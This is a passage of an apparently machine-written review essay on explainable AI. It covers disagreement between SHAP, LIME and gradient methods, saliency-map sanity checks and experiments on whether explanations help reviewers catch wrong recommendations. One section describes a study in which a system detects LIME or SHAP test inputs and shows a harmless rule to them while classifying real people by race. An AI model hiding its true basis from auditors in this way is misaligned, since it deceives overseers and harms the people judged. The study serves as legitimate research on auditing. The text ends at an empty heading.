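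Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods. In one test, a neural network predicted reoffending from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for some defendants, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applications, with twenty facts about each.

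They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to students, researchers and engineers. In 86% of the responses, people either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When the explanations disagreed, participants picked KernelSHAP two thirds of the time. Part of that preference may come from the method's reputation, which is not evidence about the particular case.

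*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that many of these disagreements aren't failures. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and KernelSHAP measures a difference from a baseline, so their scores shouldn't be expected to match. Before drawing conclusions, a developer should check that the methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, fill in absent inputs in the same way and have run long enough for their scores to stabilize. This advice seems right, and the two baselines in the benefits case show why. But it helps the developer more than the caseworker, who sees a bar chart with no mention of a baseline.

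*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between explanation methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. It found that TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree models), KernelSHAP and LIME gave similar patterns for loan duration, loan amount and the state of the applicant's current account in the German data. However, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated methods would be. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree. This may make the model easier to explain, but the agreement can then no longer serve as an independent check.

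### A model built to hide its use of race

SHAP and LIME both test a model on altered cases, many of which resemble no real person. To get the score of 0.55, for instance, the agency had to score a recent mover with complete papers, a combination that may be very rare in its files. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this.

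The researchers started with a classifier that labelled defendants as high or low risk purely by race. They then trained a second model, fairly easily, to tell real records from the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP generates. The finished system used the racist classifier for real records and a harmless rule based on an irrelevant input for artificial ones.

LIME then ranked the irrelevant input first for every defendant in the test set, even though the system still classified all the real people by race. SHAP was misled less often. It failed to rank race first for 84% of defendants when the harmless rule used one irrelevant input and for 67% when it used two. SHAP's contributions must sum to a fixed total, so some of the effect tends to remain with race. The disguise also changed some of the system's decisions. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with the original racist classifier on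 only 91% of real defendants, and on 75% to 80% of cases in two other datasets.

An honest agency will not build such a system, but it may buy one from a vendor with something to hide. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. Comparing methods also helps somewhat, since the systems built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. A simpler way to expose this particular fraud is to sort the decisions on real defendants by race, because the labels followed race every time in the version built to fool LIME and 91% of the time in the version built to fool SHAP. The attack is therefore a strong reason not to accept SHAP or LIME charts as proof that a system is fair. It is a weaker reason to doubt the charts of a developer with no motive to cheat, although those charts still depend partly on cases that never occur.

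### Highlighted regions on an image

A system that reads X-rays or skin photographs takes thousands of pixels as input, so developers show each pixel's contribution in a coloured overlay called a saliency map. If the colours fall on the lung shadow, the map looks right to a doctor. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps that look right depend on the model at all.

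In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map each time. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so the network could only memorise them and did no better than chance on new images. A map that explains what a network learned should change substantially in both tests.

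Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions, passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce crisper pictures, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network was random, although the values behind it had changed sign in many places. A radiologist who judges such a map by eye could easily approve one from an untrained network.

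*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images and the task. When an image contains little besides the object, a method may highlight that object for both a trained and a random network. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that one and passed the test. A failure may therefore be due as much to the test images as to the method.

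Newer methods still do poorly on the original check. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran it on a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images. A correlation of 1 would mean that randomising the weights left the ranking of the pixels unchanged. For Grad-CAM, the correlation was 0.39 after the final classifying layer was randomised and below 0.2 once most of the network was. For SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, it was 0.75, 0.81 and about 0.3 at successive steps of the randomisation. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from a new method, SplitLRP, had a correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers were randomised.

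Passing the check proves little, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong region. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, describes a stricter test in which researchers delete the highlighted pixels and retrain the model. On this test, several methods did barely better than a random ranking of the pixels. But the result also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels, a problem that also affects removal tests on text.

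### Models simple enough to read

In response to these problems, Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that high-stakes decisions should use models people can interpret directly, rather than opaque models that have to be explained. As Slack and colleagues summarise her argument, an explanation added afterwards may not match the model, and it shows correlations rather than the original computation. If the model is a short formula or a small decision tree, the reviewer can read the computation itself.

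The benefits agency could use a points table that starts at 0.60 and subtracts 0.15 for missing proof of residence and 0.05 for a recent move. The applicant would score 0.40 instead of 0.38, because the table leaves out the extra 0.02 that the original model subtracts when both facts apply. The Shapley values of −0.16 and −0.06 each include half of that 0.02. She would still be below 0.50, and the caseworker could calculate the score himself.

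The usual objection to simple models is that they lose accuracy. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep neural networks often predict better. The difference seems moderate in credit, where *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* describes the advantage of tree ensembles over a standard linear method as "material but not overwhelming", though it may still matter to a lender with a million loans. The objection is much stronger for images, because a short table of points can't produce a diagnosis from pixels.

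Readers can also misuse a readable model. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. A readable formula can also discriminate through an innocent-looking input, such as a postcode that correlates with race. Correlated inputs remain a problem even in simple models. Lasso, a common method for fitting short formulas, may keep one of two correlated inputs and drop the other. Caraker and colleagues calculate that it overweights the dominant input by an infinite factor. The caseworker could see exactly which input the formula used, but the selection of that input might still be an accident of training.

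None of these replies supports using the added explanation in place of reading the model. For a benefits decision with a few dozen inputs, Rudin's position seems the better default. An agency that wants a complex model should first measure how much less accurate the simple one is.

### A true reason that leaves the person refused

Arunkumar studied explanations of requests denied under written eligibility rules, which are about as readable as a decision system can be. Even so, the explanations often failed his test. An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would make the rule program reverse the denial. When a denial had several independent reasons, explanations that gave one of them in full passed 49% of the time, practically the same as the 48% for explanations that gave none in full. Explanations that covered two or more reasons passed 75% of the time.

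Stronger models did much better on these denials. The smallest open models had pass rates of 23–70%, compared with 92–99% for the leading commercial models. Letting four open models reason before answering raised their pass rates from 40–77% to 89–99%. But the leading models averaged only 84% on denials with four or more reasons, where applicants most need a full list.

Gemma-4-31B passed 97% of the time with the rules in its prompt and 58% without them. On public housing cases, the rates were 100% and 15%. When a support system asks a language model to explain a score it cannot inspect, the model's position is similar to Gemma's without the rules, although Arunkumar tested fixed rules, not scoring models.

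The test is also lenient, because an explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would make the request succeed. Arunkumar asked three small models to tell the person exactly what to change, then ran the rule program with those changes. The request succeeded for only 17% to 21% of the explanations. When he instead gave the same models every reason from the rule program and asked them only to word the explanation, 95% of their explanations passed the lenient test. An agency that owns its rule software can supply the reasons in the same way. A language model extracted the reasons from each explanation, but the resulting verdicts matched those based on Arunkumar's own labels in 95% of a sample of 200.

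Some denials would stand whatever the applicant could reasonably change. In the three benefit systems, this was true of 45% to 86% of the possible denials that had several reasons, often because of a fixed fact such as citizenship. Telling the applicant this would be the most useful explanation and would save her another application, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' explanations include it.

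## Do explanations help reviewers catch wrong recommendations?

The benefits agency employs caseworkers partly to catch the system's mistakes. An explanation can closely reflect the actual basis for a recommendation and still not help them, if they read it and approve the same mistakes they would have approved without it. Researchers test for this by giving some people a set of recommendations with explanations and others the same set without them, after including a known number of wrong recommendations.

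### What accuracy can hide

Suppose the caseworkers review 100 yes-or-no cases, and the system is right in 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement | 85% | 95% |
| Recovery rate | 50% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 68 + 10 = 78 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

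Agreement here means the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer accepts. The recovery rate is the share of wrong recommendations where the reviewer still decides correctly. Overreliance means accepting a wrong recommendation.

With these explanations, the caseworkers catch 4 of the system's errors instead of 10. Correct decisions still rise from 78 to 80, but only because the caseworkers overrule the system less often when it is right. An agency that measured only accuracy would therefore keep the explanations, even though it could also get 80 correct decisions by following the system every time.

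The effect on accuracy depends on how good the system is. If p is the share of recommendations that are right,

accuracy = p × agreement + (1 − p) × recovery rate

In the example, explanations raise agreement by 10 points and lower recovery by 30, so they improve the caseworkers' accuracy only if the system is right more than 75% of the time. If it were right 60% of the time, the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy from 71% to 65%. Explanations can therefore have the same effect on reviewers' behaviour in two experiments but opposite effects on their accuracy.

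In yes-or-no cases, adding agreement and recovery rate gives a quick check on whether reviewers can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Reviewers who accepted recommendations at random would total 100%, whatever share they accepted. For example, accepting 90% would give an agreement of 90% and a recovery rate of 10%. The caseworkers' total falls from 135% without explanations to 115% with them, so they are closer to guessing when they see explanations.

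Some studies can't measure whether explanations help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, and lists this as a limitation. In such a study, anything that persuades people to accept the advice will improve their accuracy.

### When the system is no better than the reviewer

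*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which explanations helped people decide, but in every one the system would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% with help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. People who start near chance will gain from accepting such a model's advice more often, even if the explanation that persuades them contains no information.

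Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the system and people were about equally accurate. Crowdworkers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, helped by a classifier that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 65% of the time. About 100 people took part in each condition. Some saw a recommendation with a confidence figure, while others also saw an explanation (highlighted text for the reviews, a short written argument for the LSAT). For the reviews, the largest bonuses required accuracy above 90%, so nobody could earn them just by following the classifier.

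On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% when they saw the recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. Adding explanations to the recommendation and confidence figure did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the system was right, but made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong. On the book reviews, accuracy was 5% higher with explanations even when the system was wrong. Most people could recognise the classifier's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on it less after seeing some obvious ones. Participants also learned after every review whether they had been right, whereas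 a caseworker seldom finds out, and then only if an applicant appeals.

### Doctors reading scans

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how a systematically wrong medical model affects clinicians' diagnoses. Hospital clinicians read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 231 of them saw only the model's predictions and 226 also saw explanations. Each explanation was a saliency map, or heat map, of the chest X-ray.

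*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the clinicians' university, Michigan, reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The researchers also trained models to be biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover, even when they highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density.

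The heat maps failed when the model was biased, which is when reviewers needed them. The harm from the biased model was almost four times as large as the benefit from the accurate model without maps. A hospital that tested only the accurate model might have concluded that heat maps are mildly useful. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means. A coloured patch over the ribs shows which part of the image the model relied on, but the doctor still has to work out that the model used thin bones as a sign of old age, and old age as a sign of pneumonia.

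Even with an ordinary model, heat maps may help reviewers little more than the recommendation alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated this study as having a low risk of bias, a rating it gave to only 15.7% of the studies it included.

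Written explanations seem riskier. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students examine 80 chest X-rays each. An AI system suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short text and 20 with both.

Across all images, the type of explanation made no significant difference. But when the system was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. They agreed with the system 67.3% of the time when it gave only text explanations, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

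Participants also liked the text explanations best. They believed they were using four different systems, and on average they judged the one with heat maps 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier had produced every suggestion. A model trained on real radiology reports wrote the text after the classifier had picked a finding. The text sounded like a colleague's report, which may be why participants trusted it too much.

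### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, including a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared how well such explanations and search results helped 80 crowdworkers check facts. People relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not replace reading the retrieved passages, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences.

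The best result for language-model explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They chose ten hard LSAT questions, six that ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly and four that it had answered incorrectly, and gave them to 80 university students along with its answers. The students earned money for each correct answer.

| Shown with the recommended answer | Agreement | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
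|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations improved both agreement and recovery. Only the students who saw them scored above 60%, the score they would have got by always following the model, but they still left more than half of the model's wrong answers uncorrected.

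The LSAT comparison had only 20 students in each condition and no group that worked unaided. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy. This is unlikely for two different measures and may be a copying error, so the evidence for a difference in recovery is weaker than the evidence for a difference in accuracy.

ChatGPT-5's explanations may have worked better than the expert ones because of how each set was written. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, one of whom had written a logical argument for each wrong option in the same style as the explanations of the right answers. ChatGPT-5 was instead told to describe each of the four options and say how it related to the question. If the students saw all four comments, they could compare the model's choice with the alternatives and may have noticed when the argument for a wrong answer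 was weak.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied high school graduates who could hardly check the answers themselves. Each participant saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants only had to judge whether each answer was correct, so they could catch an error without solving the problem.

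| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their figures don't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but didn't change acceptance of wrong ones. They also claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest among participants who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and was between 40.9% and 43.9% for the rest.

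The result for the one-sided argument fits their conclusion a little better, since participants who saw it accepted more wrong answers than those who saw no explanation. But each condition had 25 people judging four wrong answers each, so the difference of four percentage points is only about four judgements. Participants who saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but their advantage over those who saw no explanation is about seven judgements and could also be due to chance.

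Participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers whether they saw a trace, a summary or a one-sided argument, about as many as they accepted with no explanation. These are the explanations reviewers are most likely to get from a commercial product.

### Noticing that the reasoning is flawed

A caseworker can catch a bad recommendation by reading its memo only if the memo contains a visible flaw and he notices it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice such flaws. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning given for it. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and planted a single kind of error in the rest. They asked each participant directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

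| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5% of participants reported an error where the researchers had planted none, the true detection rate for missing steps may be closer to 25% than to 40%. Reviewers would probably do worse if nobody asked them to look for errors. Participants trusted reasoning with a missing step slightly less than intact reasoning, but agreed with its verdict almost as much.

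This result is discouraging because the rationales in the hint tests typically failed by leaving something out. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in the unaltered reasoning of six models. Their participants could see the scenario and the picture, so they were able to work out what was missing. A caseworker who can't open the psychiatric report has less information for doing this.

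Confident wording, such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. That figure combines intact and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people worse at finding errors or just less willing to report any. It had no detectable effect on how much participants agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system.

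Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, found that stated confidence affected whether people accepted a model's answer. They showed 68 people a series of factual questions, each with a model's answer and rationale. Participants accepted the answer 96% of the time when the rationale ended with a sentence expressing certainty, 84% when that sentence expressed doubt and 91% when there was no such sentence. An error in the rationale had a smaller effect, lowering acceptance from 94% to 86%.

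The fall from 94% to 86% may not show that people caught wrong answers. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale places Miami in California, but the answer, "no", is still correct. If the other questions worked the same way, everyone who rejected an answer because of its rationale made a wrong decision, and the study measures agreement with answers, not recovery from wrong ones. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefits agency who finds a silly mistake in a memo may overturn a refusal that was right on other grounds.

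### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation helps seems to depend a good deal on whether the reviewer can check it. An LSAT question has a short argument and four options on the page, so a student can compare the explanation with the text line by line. Cohen and colleagues also tried visual puzzles, in which people have to find the missing picture in a pattern. Participants who saw language-model explanations recovered from 16.2% of wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the two groups had different puzzles and different models. On the LSAT, however, explanations did better than probabilities. The order may have reversed because it is hard to match a sentence about shapes to the shapes themselves.

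In an earlier experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the model's answer and then its explanation. The students' accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after they saw the answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation didn't improve their accuracy.

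Reviewing a benefits file partly resembles both tasks. The caseworker can check a sentence about income against a payslip, much as a student checks an LSAT explanation, but he has far less evidence for checking a sentence about whether the applicant's account of her symptoms is credible.

Expertise also matters, though not always in the expected direction. Palod and colleagues asked participants how well they knew each problem. Those who said they knew the answer judged correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, 79% with a reasoning summary and only 64% with a full trace. Those who could not solve the problem were right 47% of the time with no explanation and 59% with a trace. The problems were meant to be too hard for these participants, so probably few of them said they knew the answer. Still, it makes sense that explanations help most when people have no other way to judge, though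 these people are also the least able to spot a bad explanation.

Confidence can protect reviewers from a model's wrong answers, but it can also keep them from accepting correct ones. In the staged experiment, students whose first answer differed from the model's switched to the model's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% of the time when they were most confident.

The accuracy of an explanation also affects whether reviewers catch a wrong suggestion. In the X-ray study, three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the system's suggestion was wrong but the text was comparatively accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the suggestion than when they saw no explanation. Poorly rated explanations of wrong suggestions tended to help, because their visible mistakes revealed that the suggestion was wrong.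 Heat maps and combined explanations were more useful than text in this respect.

True statements in an explanation are weak evidence that the recommendation is right. Suppose a memo correctly quotes the residence rule and gives the applicant's income, but applies the income limit for a single person to a family of four. Every citation the caseworker opens will be accurate, and each one may make him more willing to accept the recommended refusal.

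In most of these experiments, the system was wrong between 16% and 50% of the time, which is another reason for caution. The researchers also often told participants that the system was fallible. A system in regular use should be wrong less often, and a caseworker who sees one bad recommendation in fifty may stop looking for them. The recovery rates above would then be too optimistic. This is a guess, because none of these experiments followed reviewers over months of ordinary work.

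### Does it help if the explanation is faithful?

In principle, a faithful explanation should help reviewers more than one that is only plausible, because it would reveal mistakes such as treating annual pay as monthly pay. None of the experiments above tested this, which would require keeping the recommendation and the persuasiveness of the text the same and varying only whether the explanation reflects the actual basis.

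A few studies come close to testing whether more faithful explanations help reviewers more. In one, Bansal and colleagues used beer and book reviews to compare highlights that LIME had calculated from the classifier with phrases a co-author had picked by hand. The hand-picked phrases had no connection with the classifier, so they could match its actual basis only by luck. People clearly preferred the hand-picked phrases, but the two kinds of highlights led to similar accuracy. However, LIME is only moderately faithful, and its highlights were also less convincing. Any benefit from their greater faithfulness could have offset the harm from their being less convincing.

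In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, the reasoning traces were at least text that DeepSeek-R1 had produced on the way to its answers. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, without access to R1's computation. Yet participants rated 83% of these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. They accepted 54% of wrong answers when shown the traces and 58% when shown the arguments, a difference too small to mean much.

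*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a more direct design, tested on ten cases. Doctors received the same dose recommendation with a false explanation, made by shuffling the inputs and their contributions so that each input had the wrong number. Nobody told the doctors that the explanation was false. But experts had also checked that the shuffled explanations did not resemble any plausible clinical situation, so doctors who reacted to them might have been reacting to their implausibility or to their unfaithfulness.

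The study of biased models by Jabbour and colleagues is the strongest reason for doubt. If the heat maps correctly showed that the model was using the patients' bones, they revealed much of its actual basis, which was plainly a bad one. The clinicians still did no better with them. A faithful explanation can expose an error only to someone who understands what it shows and why that is wrong. A written statement that "this patient's age raised the pneumonia score" might have helped, but the study did not test one.

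The benefits agency could run the missing experiment on closed files whose correct outcome it knows. It would pick cases the system got wrong for a known reason and write two equally fluent and confident memos for each. One would state the real reason, such as the mistaken monthly income, and the other would defend the same refusal without mentioning it. Each caseworker would see one of the two. If the faithful memo raised the recovery rate from 30% to 50%, the agency would need about 90 wrong recommendations in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more if each caseworker reviewed several. The LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues had 80 in each condition, and the experiment by Palod and colleagues had about 100, with four for each participant.

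## Which forms of explanation make a recommendation easier to check?

The LSAT students who did well with ChatGPT-5's explanations could compare each one with a short argument on the page. Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the recommendation with less effort than solving the case afresh.

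Fok and Weld support this with 29 results from earlier studies, checking whether a person and a system together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five results where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, and in none of the 21 where they judged that it did not. In the other three, people did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence figure. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgements themselves after the results were known. They also judged that written arguments about LSAT questions don't allow verification, which fits poorly with the later success of such arguments from ChatGPT-5.

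The possible gain is easy to calculate. Suppose a system is right a share *a* of the time, a reviewer working alone is right a share *h* of the time, and the explanation lets him recognise every right recommendation. He accepts those and solves the rest himself, so

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

If the system is right 80% of the time and the caseworker 70%, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 94% of the time. That figure is optimistic, because the cases the system gets wrong are often hard for the caseworker too.

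### A maze, a contract and a prognosis

Suppose a system says that a maze has a way out and highlights the path. Finding a path through a large maze is slow, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. If it does, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

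Quoting the relevant contract clause makes a recommendation easier to check. If a system advises a tenant that she may leave on 60 days' notice and quotes the clause, her adviser can read it in seconds instead of searching a forty-page contract. But the quotation doesn't show whether another clause forbids notice in the first year. The adviser still has to look for exceptions, though he now knows which clause they would have to override.

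A doctor cannot confirm a prognosis from anything on the screen. A system may predict that a patient will return to hospital within 30 days and list her age, kidney function and two earlier admissions. Her doctor can confirm all three facts without learning whether the prediction is right, because another patient with the same record may stay well. He most needs to know how accurate the system has been for similar patients. The explanation may still expose a gross fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung, but the diagnosis could still be correct, so he has to work out the diagnosis himself from the beginning.

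### Making the check cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) varied how much effort checking took in five experiments with 731 crowdworkers. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its highlighted path ran through a wall.

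| Change | Mazes | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | Easy and medium | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added to the suggestion | Hard | Fell |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted path | Medium and hard | Higher, about the same as with no explanation |
| Path turns blue after it crosses a wall | Hard | 0% |
| Bonus per correct maze raised from $0.01 to $0.50 | Hard | Fell |

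The easy mazes were 10 squares wide, so solving one took little more effort than checking a path. The hard ones were 50 squares wide, so the highlighted path saved participants a long search. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same kind of path, but participants had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In the last experiment, they were willing to give up about 19 more credits out of 100 for highlighted paths than for written directions.

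The 0% comes from only 15 people in an exploratory test, and the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong. A real system that could tell its path crossed a wall would presumably not have suggested that exit. The mazes also had definite answers and some of the appeal of a game, so the results may not carry over to office work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice based on costs and benefits. In a simple version of this idea, a check is worth making if

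cost of the check < chance that the recommendation is wrong × value of catching the error

Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong, and catching it saves the agency an hour of work on an appeal. On average, a check saves time only if it takes less than three minutes. If the system improves until one recommendation in 100 is wrong, the limit falls to 36 seconds. A more accurate system therefore needs explanations that are quicker to check, or caseworkers will reasonably stop checking. This calculation leaves out the harm to the applicant, so an agency shouldn't let a caseworker with a full queue decide whether to check.

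### Deciding before seeing the advice

An agency can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated system identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. Some designs showed the advice and explanation immediately. Others made participants decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

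| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No advice | Advice at once | Decide, wait or click first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the system's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The delays reduced overreliance but did not improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, correct choices fell from about 72% to 67% when the system was right, which offset most of the gain when it was wrong. Even with the delays, people who saw the system's advice did much worse on the cases it got wrong than people who had no advice.

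Participants found the designs with delays more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They also liked and trusted these designs slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. A 30-second wait on each of 40 files would add 20 minutes to a caseworker's work. The benefit was also uneven. When the system was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking went from 2% to 11% correct on the full task, which included choosing a replacement. For the others, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant.

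Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between asking people to decide before seeing the AI's advice, making them wait for it, and letting them click to see it. For an agency, asking caseworkers to decide first has the practical advantage of recording what they thought before seeing the advice.

To affect how often people accept a recommendation, a delay probably has to come before the recommendation itself, not just before the reasons for it. Sun and colleagues showed the rationale with the answer, after a short delay, or only when participants clicked a button. Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88%, respectively, and the differences were not significant. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

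### Sources and quotations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and sources separately in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 US adults yes-or-no questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to web pages, and some with both.

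| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Minutes spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.39 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.44 |

Sources alone helped people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they added about half a minute when the answer was wrong. But people preferred explanations, rating the quality of the justification for wrong answers 5.5 out of 7 with an explanation and 3.9 with sources alone. When the answer was wrong, an explanation also cut the share of people who would have asked a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

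Participants in Kim and colleagues' study opened a link in only 22% to 28% of the cases that included links. A support system should therefore put the relevant passage beside each claim, so that the caseworker doesn't have to open a document to find it. This is an inference, because the study tested lists of links, not quotations. The closest support is in Fok and Weld's review, where the successes included factual questions that people could check against an extract from a trusted source. The quotations also have to be accurate, and the citation audits show that an agency can't assume they will be.

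### Arguments for and against

The example of the three exits suggests why a reviewer might need the case for each option. Palod and colleagues tested such two-sided explanations and found that people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than they did with no explanation. Their figures show that reasoning summaries also improved both, by a smaller margin, although they claim that no other kind of explanation did.

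Two-sided explanations seemed to help people who were unsure. Participants who thought they might solve a problem given time judged 64% of answers correctly with both sides and 47% with no explanation. Those who thought they already knew the answer did worse with both sides, judging 62% correctly compared with 80% with no explanation. These subgroups are small, so the design is promising but far from proven.

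Including an objection to the recommendation also gives the reviewer more to check, because a language model asked for an objection will usually supply one, whether or not it is sound. If the memo argues that the applicant's bank statements prove her residence, that argument needs a supporting quotation as much as the argument for refusal does.

### Evidence without a recommendation

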